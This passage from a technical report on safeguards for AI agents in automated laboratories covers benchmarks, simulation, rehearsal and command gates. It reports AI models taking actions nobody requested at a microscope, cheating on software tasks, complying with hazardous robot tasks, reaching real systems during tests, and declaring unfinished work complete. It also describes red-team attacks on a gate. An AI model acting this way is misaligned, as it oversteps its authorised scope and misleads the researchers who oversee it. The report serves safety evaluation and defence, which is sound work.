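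The score is the share of requests that receive an answer violating the safety policy, so lower is better. Among the 26 general-purpose models in the main results, DeepSeek-R1 scored 84.9%, GPT-4.1 50.3%, GPT-5 20.4% and Claude 4 Sonnet with extended reasoning 10.6%. GPT-5 did much better in chemistry (12.2%) and physics (10.4%) than in pharmacology (41.8%). None of these models is newer than August 2025, so these results are also out of date.

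More recent models refuse more reliably, at least in conversation. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 both got the maximum score on *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026), a refusal test that is not specific to laboratories. In Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, a single attempt to get help with chemical weapons succeeds 1.4% of the time with GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% with Gemini 4 Neon, both released in November 2026. Two newer tests are specific to science. *SciHazard* (2026) covers 12 disciplines, and the chemistry test described in *Introducing DualChem* (Sehwag, 2026) uses requests that could serve either research or harm.

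A model that refuses hazardous requests in conversation may not refuse them when it controls machinery. In September 2026 the group Robocurve published RoboHarm, a test in which GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and the robot-control model MolmoAct2 operated real two-armed robots. *AI robot arms were told to stab, burn and poison* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the researchers ordered five deliberately hazardous tasks. In 300 trials the models explicitly refused 22 times, and 20 of those refusals came from one model on one task. The models and requests differ from those in the conversation tests, so the comparison is not clean, but the result is still a good reason not to use a chat score as evidence about an agent that controls robot arms.

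Refusal is mostly irrelevant to preventing accidents, because an agent can respond to a reasonable request with a dangerous plan. For example, a chemist might ask an agent to shorten a synthesis, and the agent might do so by adding all the reagent at once. A model that refuses every request for explosives could still write that plan.

### Scoring the whole movement

*SafeLab*, a simulated benchmark presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, scores a robot's whole trajectory, because a small error in position, force or tilt can spill a liquid or damage equipment irreversibly. A test that checked only the final position would pass a robot that put a beaker in the right place after spilling half its contents. The benchmark has 64 tasks in nine categories and 63 calibrated laboratory assets, the simulated objects that robots work with. An automated expert supplies 6,400 demonstrations,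 an average of 100 per task.

The benchmark reports a success rate, the share of attempts that reach the goal, and a Safe Success Rate, the share that reach it without a safety violation at any point. *SafeLab* evaluated five control policies, the trained programs that turn observations into movements. The Safe Success Rate was more than 30 percentage points below the success rate in each of three areas: liquid handling, operating instruments and rearranging glassware.

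Better policies do not necessarily close this gap. *SafeVLA-Bench* (2026) applied a similar test to general manipulation outside the laboratory. In one set of simulated tasks, success ranged from 43.1% for the weakest policy in a comparable group to 81.9% for the strongest, but the safety score stayed between 48.9% and 52.0%. Nearly half of each policy's successes were unsafe. Anyone who picks a policy from a leaderboard of success rates therefore learns almost nothing about its safety.

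Training directly on safety seems to help. *SafeLab* left each trained policy unchanged and used reinforcement learning to train a second program that makes small, bounded corrections to the policy's movements. This raised the Safe Success Rate by 33.1 to 43.0 points in simulation.

They also replayed 50 trajectories on a physical robot, and the simulated and real safety outcomes agreed in 43 of them (86%). With so few replays, the true rate could plausibly be between about 74% and 93%. The robot repeated recorded movements without reacting to what it saw, so the replays tested the simulator's physics, not how a policy would behave on a real bench. This accuracy is enough to reject a policy that keeps spilling in simulation, but not to approve one that doesn't. Simulating a particular experiment before running it is a separate check.

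### Agents on a real microscope

An atomic force microscope measures a surface by moving a very sharp tip across it on a flexible arm, the cantilever. A wrong movement can break the tip or ruin the sample. Mandal, Soni and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Microscopy Experiments through Large Language Model Agents*, connected language models to an atomic force microscope through a system called AILA. A planner passes each request either to an agent that writes Python code to operate the microscope or to one that analyses the images.

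AFMBench has 100 tasks for a physical atomic force microscope, including adjusting settings, taking images and calculating friction. Of these, 69 need more than one tool and 44 count as advanced. GPT-4o completed 65% of the tasks and GPT-3.5 completed 32.8%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had outperformed other models on written questions about materials, but it did much worse than GPT-4o on AFMBench, largely because it kept assigning work to the wrong agent. This is one of the few direct comparisons between written knowledge and conduct at an instrument. All four models in the study date from 2024 or earlier, so the percentages are not a guide to how current models perform.

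More importantly, GPT-4o took actions that nobody had requested. When told only to change the cantilever, it also moved the tip in potentially risky ways. When asked to take an image and calculate friction, it again took extra actions. Mandal and colleagues call this "sleepwalking" and also saw it in other models. They report no damage from it, and some of the results were correct. It is unclear how often this happened. They attribute errors in 15% of GPT-4o's runs to not following instructions, but their error categories add up to about 38%, while they give the total as 29%.

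The researchers removed documentation for critical operations, such as laser alignment and factory calibration, from the material the agent could consult. They also prohibited software installation, and the agent failed, as intended, when a prompt told it to install a Python library. Removing documentation is a weaker safeguard than blocking a command because a model may remember or guess the missing function, and the installation test doesn't check for this.

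*Big Brains, Tiny Board* (Sadler, Graham and Worley, 2026) later cited the finding to argue that safeguards inside a model are not enough for an agent that runs a camera in a fly incubator, but it did not test the finding. The work on scanning-tunnelling-microscope agents used different tasks, so it is not a replication either. Mandal and colleagues have published all 100 tasks, and rerunning them with 2026 models would show whether sleepwalking has become rarer.

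More recent evidence about conduct comes from software tasks. Gray Swan measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks, and Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs, averaged over 25 scenarios. Cheating on a software task is not the same as moving a tip without being asked, but a laboratory should worry about both, because an agent that takes shortcuts to pass a check might also skip a slow calibration.

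### A protocol for complete experiments

AFMBench mostly measures whether an agent completes a task. *Making Self-Driving Laboratories Auditable* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a protocol, L3-Bench, that would also measure safety and recovery. "L3" stands for a level of autonomy at which the system adjusts an experiment as it runs, in response to measurements. The protocol scores complete episodes, from the submission of a task until the task finishes, rolls back or stops safely.

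The protocol has three groups of scenarios. In the first, a robot dilutes samples across a plate of small wells. In the second, it performs a titration, adjusting how fast it adds a liquid according to readings such as pH or colour. In the third, the testers introduce faults such as displaced containers, slipping grips, stiff caps and lost messages. They also add noise or delays to measurements, or replace a device with another that does the same job.

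Each episode has three main results. The first is the physical outcome, scaled between fixed lower and upper reference values:

Y = (y − y_min) ÷ (y_max − y_min)

The second is the safety violation rate, the share of operations with at least one violation, including any that occur while the system is waiting. The third is the cost in time:

C = t + η₁ × retries + η₂ × human interventions

Here t is the elapsed time, and the weights η₁ and η₂ convert retries and interventions into units of time. With illustrative weights of 2 minutes per retry and 15 per intervention, a 60-minute run with three retries and one intervention has a score of 81 minutes. Without these penalties, a system that needs constant intervention could score as well as one that works alone.

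Zhang and colleagues also distinguish four aspects of safety: how often the system violates a limit, how many hazardous actions the safeguards stop, how many normal actions they block by mistake, and how long the system takes to reach a safe state after a failure. A low violation rate means little without the others, because there will be no violations if a safeguard blocks every command or if the test includes no dangerous situations. The testers must set their pass marks before they see any results.

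This is the most useful of the designs for someone planning a test, but it is still only a design. Zhang and colleagues have not yet trained the model they intend to evaluate, and they list the full results and the hardware safety statistics as pending. Nobody knows whether the scores would distinguish a safe laboratory from an unsafe one.

### Do poor scores prove that safeguards are necessary?

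*Safe-SDL* argues that the failures of language models on LabSafety Bench show that safeguards built into the laboratory are "essential rather than optional". The conclusion is right, but this argument for it is weak.

A wrong answer in a written test does not necessarily mean that the model would give a dangerous command. The hazard it missed may not exist at the bench in question, or the model may have been able to find it in a safety data sheet. A low score alone also does not settle whether a model can be trusted with instruments, since the PhD participants scored 45.9%. Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, re-examined the advice that language models gave in a biology study and found that accuracy rose between the models of mid-2025 and those of 2026. If poor scores were the reason for safeguards, a laboratory could remove them as soon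 as a new model did well.

A better argument for interlocks is that people who know the correct procedure sometimes make mistakes. The people who broke the dosing device's glass door by leaving out one line of code presumably knew that the door had to be open. Laboratories put interlocks on the lasers and high-voltage supplies that trained staff use because the consequences of a mistake can be severe. An agent's instruments need interlocks for the same reason, whatever the agent's test score.

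### Would excellent scores make them unnecessary?

An agent with a perfect score could still fail in an experiment in several ways. A written question states the relevant facts, but during an experiment the agent may have to remember them. It may know that heating a sealed vessel is dangerous and still turn on the heater at step 200 because it has forgotten that it closed a valve at step 12. Sensor readings can also mislead it, as they did when the microscope motor jammed. It can also persist with a failing plan, like the trapped-ion agent that did not recognise that its approach had stalled.

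Small error rates also add up. Suppose an agent makes one hazardous mistake per 1,000 decisions, which would be a 99.9% score on a test of single decisions. If it makes 200 decisions a day and the mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one in a day is

1 − 0.999²⁰⁰ ≈ 18%,

and over five days it is about 63%. Real mistakes are unlikely to be independent. An agent with a wrong belief about one solvent may be safe for months and then repeat the same error in every run that uses it, which an average score would not reveal.

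High scores are a reason to prefer one model over another, but not to remove an interlock. A planner that understands hazards sends fewer bad commands to the gate, so the laboratory wastes less time on rejections. It may also notice a danger that nobody wrote into the operating envelope, and when no person is watching, its knowledge may be the only protection against that danger.

### A test plan for a new model or version

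No published benchmark covers a particular laboratory's equipment, so each laboratory needs its own small test. The following plan combines the methods above.

1. Record the exact model version, the system prompt, the tools, the documentation and the settings. The test result applies only to this combination. Mandal and colleagues found that small changes in a prompt substantially altered GPT-4o's performance.
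2. Write the pass marks down before starting. Any attempt to bypass a safeguard should count as a failure, even if the task succeeds.
3. Turn the laboratory's hazard worksheet into open-ended questions. Leave a necessary fact, such as the heat of reaction, out of some of them, so that the right answer is to ask for it. Keep the questions private, because a model that has seen them in training can pass without understanding them.
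4. Run complete tasks with the instruments disconnected or simulated, and score every step. Introduce faults from the worksheet, such as a stirrer bar that has slipped or a thermometer that has stopped updating. Include ordinary tasks as well, to find out whether the agent refuses harmless work.
5. Move to the real instrument with harmless materials such as dyed water, with the interlocks active and a person at the stop button. Give narrow instructions, such as "change the cantilever and do nothing else", and count every command that nobody requested.
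6. Repeat the runs enough times to support the claim. If the runs are independent, 59 without a failure give 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 5%. Getting below 1% takes 299.
7. Repeat the test whenever the model, prompt, tools or documentation change, and add every failure that has occurred since the last one. A minor change to the documentation may need only a short version, but a new model needs all of it, even if its developer describes it as an improvement. Until the new version passes, keep the old one running. If the provider can change a hosted model without notice, run a few of the questions every day and stop the agent when the answers shift.

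## Rehearsing experiments in simulation and on a cheap replica

An agent that has passed its tests can still write a bad procedure, so a laboratory needs a way to try new procedures before running them on the real equipment. It can use a software simulation or a replica testbed, which is a cheap physical copy of the laboratory where a collision costs little. Both reveal mistakes that people miss when reading code, but both also leave out parts of the real laboratory, and the builder has to know which.

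### What each kind of simulator computes

The simplest simulator is a command emulator, a program that accepts an instrument's commands and returns the replies the instrument would give. It doesn't model any physics, but it shows whether a script uses commands that exist, supplies every argument and handles a "busy" reply.

A robot-motion model contains the shapes of the arm and the objects around it. It moves the simulated arm along the planned path in small steps and reports any step at which two solid objects overlap. It also finds positions that the arm cannot reach. These checks depend on how well the model matches the room. If somebody moves the hotplate 10 cm without updating the model, the simulation still uses the old position and can miss a collision.

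Thermal and reaction models track temperature and concentration. The simplest version treats the whole flask as one body at one temperature:

heat capacity × rate of temperature change = heat from the reaction − heat removed by the bath

For the dosing robot, this is enough to show that a dose is too large for the cooling to handle, but not that reagent is collecting around a stalled stirrer bar, because the model has a single concentration for the whole flask.

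A digital twin can include any of these models, and it starts from the laboratory's current state. Delley and colleagues, who built the Google system that blocked an attempt to lower eight pipette tips into a short trough, explain that a static simulator predicts what could happen, while a twin also tracks what has happened. Their twin tracks every well, tip and plate across runs, so it can reject a transfer from a well that an earlier run emptied.

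Researchers use the term "digital twin" loosely. *PRISM* (Hsu, Setty and colleagues, 2026) applies it to a virtual copy of the robots at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago, built from manufacturers' drawings and hand measurements. Anyone offered a digital twin should ask which readings update it and how often.

| Simulator | An error it can find | An error it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Command emulator | A command with a missing argument | A valid command to enter a closed device |
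| Robot-motion model | An arm that would hit the centrifuge | A collision with something that has moved since the last measurement |
| Thermal and reaction model | A dose that releases heat too fast | A side reaction that nobody entered |
| Digital twin | A transfer from a well that is already empty | A change that no sensor or log recorded |

### Choosing the level of detail

*Safe-SDL* proposes simple models for routine steps and detailed physics, such as fluid dynamics and full reaction kinetics, for dangerous ones. This works when the inputs are known, but a detailed model needs more of them, and nobody has measured them for a new reaction. A fluid-dynamics simulation that uses a guessed heat of reaction is no more reliable than the guess, so a simple calculation with a pessimistic upper bound on that heat is safer.

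It is more practical to start from the limits in the operating envelope. For each one, the rehearsal has to compute the quantity that the limit restricts, and the simulator's error has to fit within the remaining margin:

predicted value + largest likely error ≤ limit

To check a rule about the order of steps, a simulator only has to track which doors are open and which devices are running. Checking the 150 mm exclusion zone around the neighbouring arm requires a motion model, and if that model can be wrong by 30 mm, the simulated needle has to stay at least 180 mm from the arm. Checking the limit on unreacted reagent requires a reaction model. If no available model can compute a quantity, such as the pressure from an unexpected gas, the laboratory has to run a very small physical test behind a shield.

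A model's error figure needs stronger evidence when the hazard is more severe. An estimate is enough if the worst outcome is spilled water. If the vessel could burst, somebody should first compare the model with measurements from that vessel.

### How RABIT checks a script

RABIT, a tool that Wattoo and colleagues built at the University of British Columbia, is a well-documented example of rehearsal in a working laboratory. The Hein Lab's deck has a six-jointed robot arm, a solid doser, a syringe pump, a centrifuge, a shaker and a hotplate. The team based RABIT's rules on three months of recorded commands, checks in existing scripts and input from the chemists who worked there. When the chemists disagreed with a rule implied by the recordings, the team used the chemists' rule.

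RABIT sorts equipment into containers, robot arms, dosing systems and "action devices" that heat, stir or shake. Each action has preconditions, which must be true before it runs, and postconditions, which should be true afterwards. For example, the dosing device's door must be open before the arm moves in, and RABIT then records the arm as inside.

Eleven general rules should apply in most laboratories:

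- Four are about doors. The arm may not enter a closed device, a door may not close on the arm, and a device with a door must have it shut both when it starts and while it runs.
- Two are about the arm, which may move only to an unoccupied place and may pick something up only with an empty gripper.
- Two require an action device to have a container inside it, with something in the container.
- Two govern transfers. Neither container may have a stopper on, the source must not be empty, and the destination must have room.
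- One forbids any setting, such as a temperature or stirring speed, above the device's threshold.

Four more rules are specific to the Hein Lab. Solid must go into a container before liquid. A container may enter the centrifuge only if it holds both solid and liquid, it has a stopper, and a red dot on the centrifuge faces north. A language model would be unlikely to guess the rule about the red dot.

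When a script runs, RABIT does the following:

1. It reads the current state of every device.
2. It intercepts the next command and checks the preconditions. If one is false, it stops the experiment and alerts the user.
3. If the command moves an arm, it simulates the path and looks for collisions. Without the simulator, it checks only the destination.
4. It works out the state that the command should produce, and then lets the command run.
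5. It reads the devices again. If the actual state differs from the expected one, it stops and reports a malfunction. Otherwise it returns to step 2.

The rule checks add about 0.03 seconds (1.5%) to each command. The path simulation raises the delay to about 2 seconds (112%), mainly because it runs through a graphical interface in a virtual machine. The team planned to bypass the interface before using the simulator routinely.

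### From simulator to cardboard to the real deck

Testing a safety tool means giving it dangerous commands, which can break something if the tool has a bug. Wattoo and colleagues therefore worked in three stages.

The first was a simulator supplied by the arm's manufacturer, which is accurate but contains only the arm. The team added each device as a box, along with the walls and the mounting platform. The boxes are a crude approximation, and a chemist who tried RABIT pointed out that a centrifuge is closer to a hemisphere.

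The second stage was a replica testbed with two inexpensive educational robot arms, a ViperX and a Ned2, surrounded by cardboard models and toy devices. It covered situations the simulator could not, such as two arms working together or a held vial hitting something the arm itself would clear. The last stage was the production deck, which gives the most accurate results but is slow to work with and expensive to damage.

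The team first broke each rule on purpose, and RABIT detected every violation. This showed that the code implemented the rules, but not that the rules were sufficient. For a harder test, a collaborator made 16 potentially unsafe changes to scripts, deleting commands, reordering them or changing coordinates as an inexperienced programmer might.

### Sixteen bugs

RABIT caught 8 of the 16 bugs at first and 12 after the team modified it. The extended simulator found one more. Every bug involving the dosing device's door set off an alarm.

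One bug sent the Ned2 to a spot near the vial rack while the ViperX was there, and the arms collided. Each arm has its own coordinate system. When the team converted both to a shared one, the positions were off by 3 cm on average, which is wider than many vials. The team gave up on detecting such collisions directly and added rules to prevent them. The rules either keep one arm parked while the other moves or divide the space with a virtual wall.

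Another bug deleted the line of code that picks up the vial, and the experiment continued without one. The same thing happens if the gripper's open and close commands are in the wrong order. RABIT could not detect either error, and more rules would not have helped, because the gripper had no pressure sensor and no camera was pointed at it.

RABIT did not prevent the vial from breaking after a small change to a height coordinate because the model did not account for the extra length of an object in the gripper. RABIT would have stopped the bare arm from hitting the platform. The team corrected the model.

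The extra fault that the simulator caught came from an impossible coordinate. The ViperX could not compute a path to it, so it skipped the move without reporting an error, whereas the Ned2 stops with an error. If the skipped point was meant to steer the arm around an obstacle, the next move takes the arm straight into it. The production deck uses a different model of arm from either of these, so a replica can have faults that the real equipment lacks, or lack faults that the real equipment has.

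Without the simulator, RABIT caught 12 bugs: all six that could have broken expensive equipment, four of the six that threatened the surroundings or cheaper objects, the only one that threatened glassware, and one of the three that would have wasted material.

Thirteen out of 16 is 81%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 54% to 96%. Even this wide range is optimistic, because it treats the bugs as a random sample when they all came from one person. The team also improved RABIT after seeing which bugs it had missed, so the later scores do not measure performance on new bugs. The first score, 8 of 16, does measure this, and its interval is about 25% to 75%. Wattoo and colleagues warn against reading the detection rate as the chance of catching unsafe behaviour in practice.

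RABIT raised no false alarms during the tests, which is encouraging, but readers can't calculate a false-alarm rate without a count of the harmless commands it allowed.

To set up RABIT, one Hein Lab researcher spent about three hours describing the equipment, and the team spent about four more debugging the description, in which one coordinate had the wrong sign. The researcher then tried a series of unsafe actions, and RABIT stopped all of them. The researcher said they could not have set it up alone, and recommended it mainly for training newcomers and changing workflows. RABIT does not check whether a person is standing near the arm.

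### What later systems have added

*PRISM* requires simulation for procedures that a language model writes. Hsu and colleagues asked six models from 2025 to operate robots that prepare and read plates for PCR, a method of copying DNA. Five left out the commands that open the thermocycler and the plate reader before the arm inserts a plate. People had made the same mistake with the Hein Lab's glass door.

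The simulation detected the collisions and described them in plain English, and the models used the descriptions to correct their procedures. GPT-5 passed the simulation's checks on its first attempt, and the other five models passed on their second or third. To test whether the simulation was necessary, the researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a harder task with two plates and had it review its own work instead. It found that both plates would end up in the same reader and rearranged the steps, but the procedure it then declared ready still pushed plates into closed devices. Newer models would probably do better, but a laboratory can run the simulation with any model.

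*PRISM* also checks whether objects are present, and stops the run if the simulated arm reaches for a plate that is not there or tries to put down a plate it is not holding. This would catch a deleted pick-up command like the one RABIT missed, but detecting that a real gripper has dropped a vial still takes a sensor.

RABIT reads the devices each time it starts, but a device usually cannot report how much liquid a vial contains. Delley and colleagues' twin keeps that information from earlier runs. When a communication fault interrupted a dilution on the fourth of four dyes, the agent continued from that point without repeating the first three.

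### Measured transfer to real hardware

Few groups have measured how well a laboratory simulation predicts what happens in the real laboratory. *MATTERIX* (Darvish, Sohal and colleagues, 2026) describes a digital twin that simulates robot motion, liquids, powders, heat and simple reaction kinetics together. A camera locates the glassware, the twin updates the glassware's simulated position, and the real robot arm follows the simulated one.

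The real arm placed a beaker on a hotplate correctly in 9 of 12 attempts. With so few attempts, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 43% to 95%. The failures came from errors in locating the beaker and calibrating the camera, and from differences in size between real and simulated objects. Pouring succeeded in 9 of 10 attempts. In one case, the real pour went well even though the simulated one failed when the beaker fell off the simulated table, which was the wrong size.

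The real arm poured 59.6 ± 7.9 mL on average, and the simulated one 61.3 ± 4.4 mL. The averages differ by less than 3%, but the real amounts varied more, and the risk of overflow depends on that variation. Assuming that the receiving beaker overflows at 75 mL, that the ± figures are standard deviations, and that the amounts follow a bell curve, the simulated figures predict an overflow about once in 1,000 pours and the real figures about once in 40. These rates are only illustrative, because ten pours are too few to establish the variation precisely.

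The simulated chemistry was less accurate. The reaction of hydrogen peroxide with iodide finished faster in simulation than in reality. An error in this direction is dangerous for a reaction that releases a lot of heat, because the flask holds more unreacted reagent than the simulation predicts.

Another of Darvish and colleagues' simulations lets a reaction proceed only between 30 and 70 °C, to keep the model within a realistic range. A rehearsal with this setting could not reveal a runaway reaction, because the simulated reaction would stop at 70 °C, where a real one would speed up. The system also does not yet model gases, so it cannot predict a rise in pressure from gas the reaction gives off.

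A simulator can also be accurate about one quantity and badly wrong about another. The good agreement in *SafeLab*'s replays, for instance, applies only to the movements it tested. *Zero-Shot MARL Benchmark in the Cyber-Physical Mobility Lab* (2026) gives a clearer example with small robotic vehicles, reporting 0.37 collisions per 100 metres in a basic simulation, 2.10 in a digital twin and 4.49 on the physical track. The results varied widely between runs, but on average the twin predicted fewer than half the real collisions. Its figure for driving outside the lane was within 6% of the real one, so someone who validated the twin only on lane-keeping would have trusted its collision predictions too much.

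### How a clean rehearsal can mislead

**Impure reagents.** A simulation may model only the substance named on the label, but the bottle may also contain water, a stabiliser or residue from an earlier synthesis. In the dosing example, an impurity that slowed the reaction, increasing its time constant from 8 minutes to 20, would raise the unreacted reagent to nearly twice its limit. The rehearsal would still pass because it would use the 8-minute time constant.

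Delley and colleagues' twin adds and subtracts volumes correctly but does not model how liquid moves inside a well. In one test, an agent planned 11 dilutions, each meant to halve a dye's concentration. The pipette tips worked at the very bottom of the wells, where dense dye had settled, and carried about 70% of the dye forward each time. For three of the four dyes, each step diluted the liquid by a factor of only 1.4 to 1.5. If a factor of 1.45 held for all 11 steps, the last well would be about 34 times as concentrated as planned.

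The agent detected the discrepancy in the measurements and identified poor mixing as a possible cause. A person then found the cause on video. Raising the tips by 1.5 mm and mixing over the full depth brought the factor to between 1.92 and 1.99. Dye is harmless, but the same error with a reactive solution could undermine every later concentration limit.

Hsu and colleagues run the same control software in the simulation and in the laboratory, and swap only the drivers, which are the modules that communicate with the robots. The simulation properly tests the scheduling and error handling but not the real drivers, so it would miss a driver that silently skips a move. One remedy is to run the real driver against a command emulator, and then on the instrument itself with its motors disabled.

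A planner chooses its second experiment after seeing the result of the first, so anyone rehearsing both has to invent that result. In another of Delley and colleagues' tests, an agent found that neighbouring dilutions disagreed by 15 to 20%. It stopped and designed a two-run diagnostic, which no rehearsal of the original plan could have covered. Dye clinging to the inside of the tips turned out to have added 4.9 microlitres, about 41% too much. The twin can cover unplanned steps like these because it simulates each block of commands from the current state just before the block runs. A laboratory without such a twin can rehearse with a range of invented results, including extreme values and a missing reading, and rehearse again whenever the real result leads to a step it has not rehearsed.

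*From Human Intent to Strategy Decisions* (2026) tests a robot system for sorting surgical instruments. It reports that 97.5% of placements passed validation in simulation, with a tolerance of 6 cm. This figure does not measure how a real robot would perform. The paper warns that later checks can share the simulation's errors, and it recommends calibrating positions, contact and timing against independent physical measurements.

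### Comparing the prediction with the experiment

*Safe-SDL* recommends comparing the twin's predictions with what happens, and restricting operation when they diverge. To do this, the laboratory has to save the prediction before the run and decide how large a difference is acceptable. A common measure is

z = (measured − predicted) ÷ combined uncertainty,

where the combined uncertainty is the square root of (model uncertainty² + sensor uncertainty²).

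Take the dosing robot again, adding 2 moles over 30 minutes while the bath holds the flask at 25 °C. The heat that the bath has to remove after t minutes is

111 × (1 − e^(−t/τ)) watts,

where τ is the reaction's time constant. With the expected 8 minutes, the model predicts 52 watts after five minutes. Suppose the impure reagent has slowed the reaction to 20 minutes, so the measured figure is only 25 watts. If the model is uncertain by 5 watts and the sensor by 3, the combined uncertainty is 5.8 watts and z is about −4.6. With a stopping threshold of ±3, the robot stops dosing with about 0.3 mol/L unreacted. Without the comparison, it would pass the limit of 0.56 mol/L about six minutes later.

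The warning sign in this case is too little heat, so an alarm that responds only to high readings would miss it.

A single large difference between the model's prediction and the real run is a reason to stop and find the cause. A constant offset suggests a wrong value in the model, and one that grows over weeks suggests a drifting sensor or worn equipment. Researchers should not just adjust the model to match the failed run and continue, because the adjustment might hide a fault such as a broken thermometer. If they do recalibrate the model, they should test it on runs they did not use for the calibration. The differences in those tests give a realistic error estimate for the next rehearsal.

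### Keeping the rehearsal away from real equipment

A rehearsal is safe only if its commands cannot reach the real instruments, and realistic simulators make this harder to guarantee. In *PRISM*, the interface modules determine whether a command goes to the simulation or to a robot. In *MATTERIX*, the real arm can copy the simulated arm's movements. A wrong setting could make a real robot perform a dangerous action that was meant only for the simulation.

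This has already happened with computer systems. Anthropic disclosed four incidents in 2026 in which its Claude models acted on real outside systems during tests. The instructions had described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the tests had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. Its recommendations are for software tests, but most of them carry over to a laboratory:

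- Run the rehearsal on a computer with no network route to the instruments, and keep instrument passwords and access keys off it. Where possible, switch off power to the motors and heaters as well.
- Verify the isolation before every session. A simple test is to send a harmless command, such as one that changes a status light, and confirm that the real instrument does not respond.
- Give the agent boundaries as instructions. "Do not operate the furnace" remains valid if somebody has connected the furnace by mistake, but "the furnace is not connected" becomes false.
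- Make sure that the agent can finish the task inside the simulation. According to Anthropic, agents often look for other ways to complete a task when the intended one is impossible.
- Monitor the agent's commands while it works, and end the session if one goes outside the permitted scope.

A replica testbed needs its own network and passwords, because its scripts closely resemble the real laboratory's. A digital twin needs live readings from the laboratory, so it cannot be completely disconnected, but those readings can travel over a one-way link that cannot carry commands back.

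## Checking every command before it reaches the instrument

Simulating a script protects an instrument only if the script that runs is the one that passed. An agent may edit the file after the simulation, submit the wrong version or send a command directly to the instrument. Every route between the agent and the hardware therefore needs a gate that checks each command as it arrives. Research groups have put gates in different places, from the agent's own tools to the controllers inside the instruments, and the placement affects which errors a gate can catch.

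Writing safety limits into the agent's instructions is much easier than enforcing them in code, but it was less reliable in *APEXA*, the study of an agent at Argonne's synchrotron. The study used simulated motors and 50 scenarios meant to provoke a dangerous motor command, each run with four language models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7. With the safety rules in a long prompt, 15 of the 200 trials produced a dangerous command. Nine of these were very large single movements, and four were moves to positions outside the permitted range. When the program that controls the motors enforced the same rules as five checks in code, the number fell to zero. The design guaranteed that zero, since the program sends nothing that fails a check. The more informative result is that the written rules failed in about one adversarial trial in 13.

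### Following a script through the trapped-ion gate

The best-documented gate is at Duke University, where a language model writes and runs laser experiments on trapped ions. Wang and colleagues designed it for an agent that is not malicious but may make mistakes or act on misleading text in a log. The agent can connect only to the gate and has no command line on the laboratory's computers.

Suppose the agent submits a script that scans a laser across a range of frequencies. Four things happen before the laser fires:

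1. A syntax screen breaks the script into its grammatical parts. It compares the functions that the script calls and the libraries that it imports with a deny-list, a list of forbidden constructs. These are mostly ways to reach the host computer's operating system.
2. A separate computer runs the script in a simulation, which records every operation that the script would have performed.
3. The gate compares each recorded operation with the limits for that particular device. The limits cover the frequency, strength and phase of the radio signals that control the lasers, as well as output voltages and digital pulses. One value outside its limit blocks the whole script.
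4. If everything passes, the gate issues a token, a digital permit that works once, for one call with exactly those contents. The script then goes to the laboratory's control program.

The token is valid only for the exact contents the gate approved, so changing a single digit makes it useless. If the gate approved a file name instead, the agent could change the file after the check. No language model takes part in the decision, so the same script under the same limits always gets the same answer.

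The gate lets an agent repeat a calibration without a new simulation. It stores a fingerprint of each approved script, computed from the script's full text, and issues a new token when the agent submits identical text. The stored approval never expires. If a researcher lowers a power limit on Tuesday, a script approved on Monday can still run at the old power until somebody deletes the approval by hand. Wang and colleagues accept this because simulating every script again after each change would slow down routine tuning. A laboratory could instead compute the fingerprint from the script and the limits together. A change to either would then require a new simulation, but only for scripts the agent submits again.

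### Human approval and hardware the agent never gets

Some commands are dangerous even when all their values are normal, such as switching off the field that holds the ions. The agent needs a token from a human operator to run these commands. The token can carry a quota that allows repeated use, and the operator can revoke it at any time. A quota reduces interruptions, but the operator approves later uses in advance, without seeing the state of the apparatus at the time of each use.

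Human tokens also cover instruments that the simulation does not model, such as a waveform generator that the agent used to drive a magnetic coil. If the check cannot reach a clear result, for example because the simulation computer is offline, the gate blocks the script and refers it to a person.

Wang and colleagues withheld two pieces of hardware from the agent. One is a valve that lets oxygen into the vacuum chamber. The simulation records the valve's operation, and the gate rejects any script that operates it. The other is the oven that supplies atoms to the trap, which runs from a bench power supply outside the control system. The agent has no interface to the oven, but this protects it only as long as nobody adds one, so anyone who connects the power supply later has to write limits for it first.

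### What the agent built and where it got stuck

The agent, based on Claude Opus 4.8, built a full set of calibrations in five stages, each from a short request. It cooled the ions, found the calcium line, cooled the ions' vibration almost to its lowest possible state, measured how fast a laser pulse flips the ion, and measured the coherence time, which is how long the ion's quantum state stays predictable. The operator gave advice only on the second round of cooling, advising the agent to take more data, fit whole curves instead of single points, and shorten the sequence. The agent rewrote the sequence and cut it from about 80 milliseconds to 19. Wang and colleagues have not yet compared these calibrations with the laboratory's hand-written ones.

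Cancelling the magnetic noise from the 60 Hz power line was a harder task. The agent measured the noise with the ion and sent an opposing waveform to the coil. The signal collapsed after about 180 microseconds without this correction, while the coherence time with it was about 1.5 milliseconds. Timing every measurement to the same point in the power cycle, which avoids the noise without removing it, gave almost the same coherence time. This is good evidence that the waveform cancelled the noise.

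The operator had to redirect the agent repeatedly before it got there. At first the agent adjusted only the strength and timing of the whole waveform. This stopped helping because the coil and its amplifier shift each frequency in the waveform by a different amount, but the agent kept fine-tuning the same two settings and repeatedly declared the work finished. It also fitted one set of data with a standard decay curve that did not match the shape of the data.

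Afterwards, the researchers put four of these problems to the same model in fresh sessions, and it solved all four. They conclude that the model had the knowledge it needed, but that the long record of its own attempts kept it repeating the same approach. This is plausible, although the evidence comes from a single campaign. A well-posed question also hints that something is wrong, whereas the agent had to notice that for itself during the experiment. Wang and colleagues suggest restarting the agent at intervals and having software request a critical review whenever a fit is poor. They are also building a version with a supervising agent that cannot operate hardware. The gate could not have prevented the wasted adjustments, because they all stayed within its limits.

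### Attacking the gate

The team then attacked its own gate, using a second trapped-ion apparatus at the University of Maryland that has the same type of control system. The attack used 1,932 scripts, some written by a language model and some by hand, each with a predicted outcome. About 250 further tests targeted internal parts of the gate, such as its handling of tokens.

Within the scope it was designed for, the gate rejected every intended action beyond a configured limit, including those where small changes added up over a loop, and nobody managed to reuse a token, transfer an approval to an edited script or alter the log.

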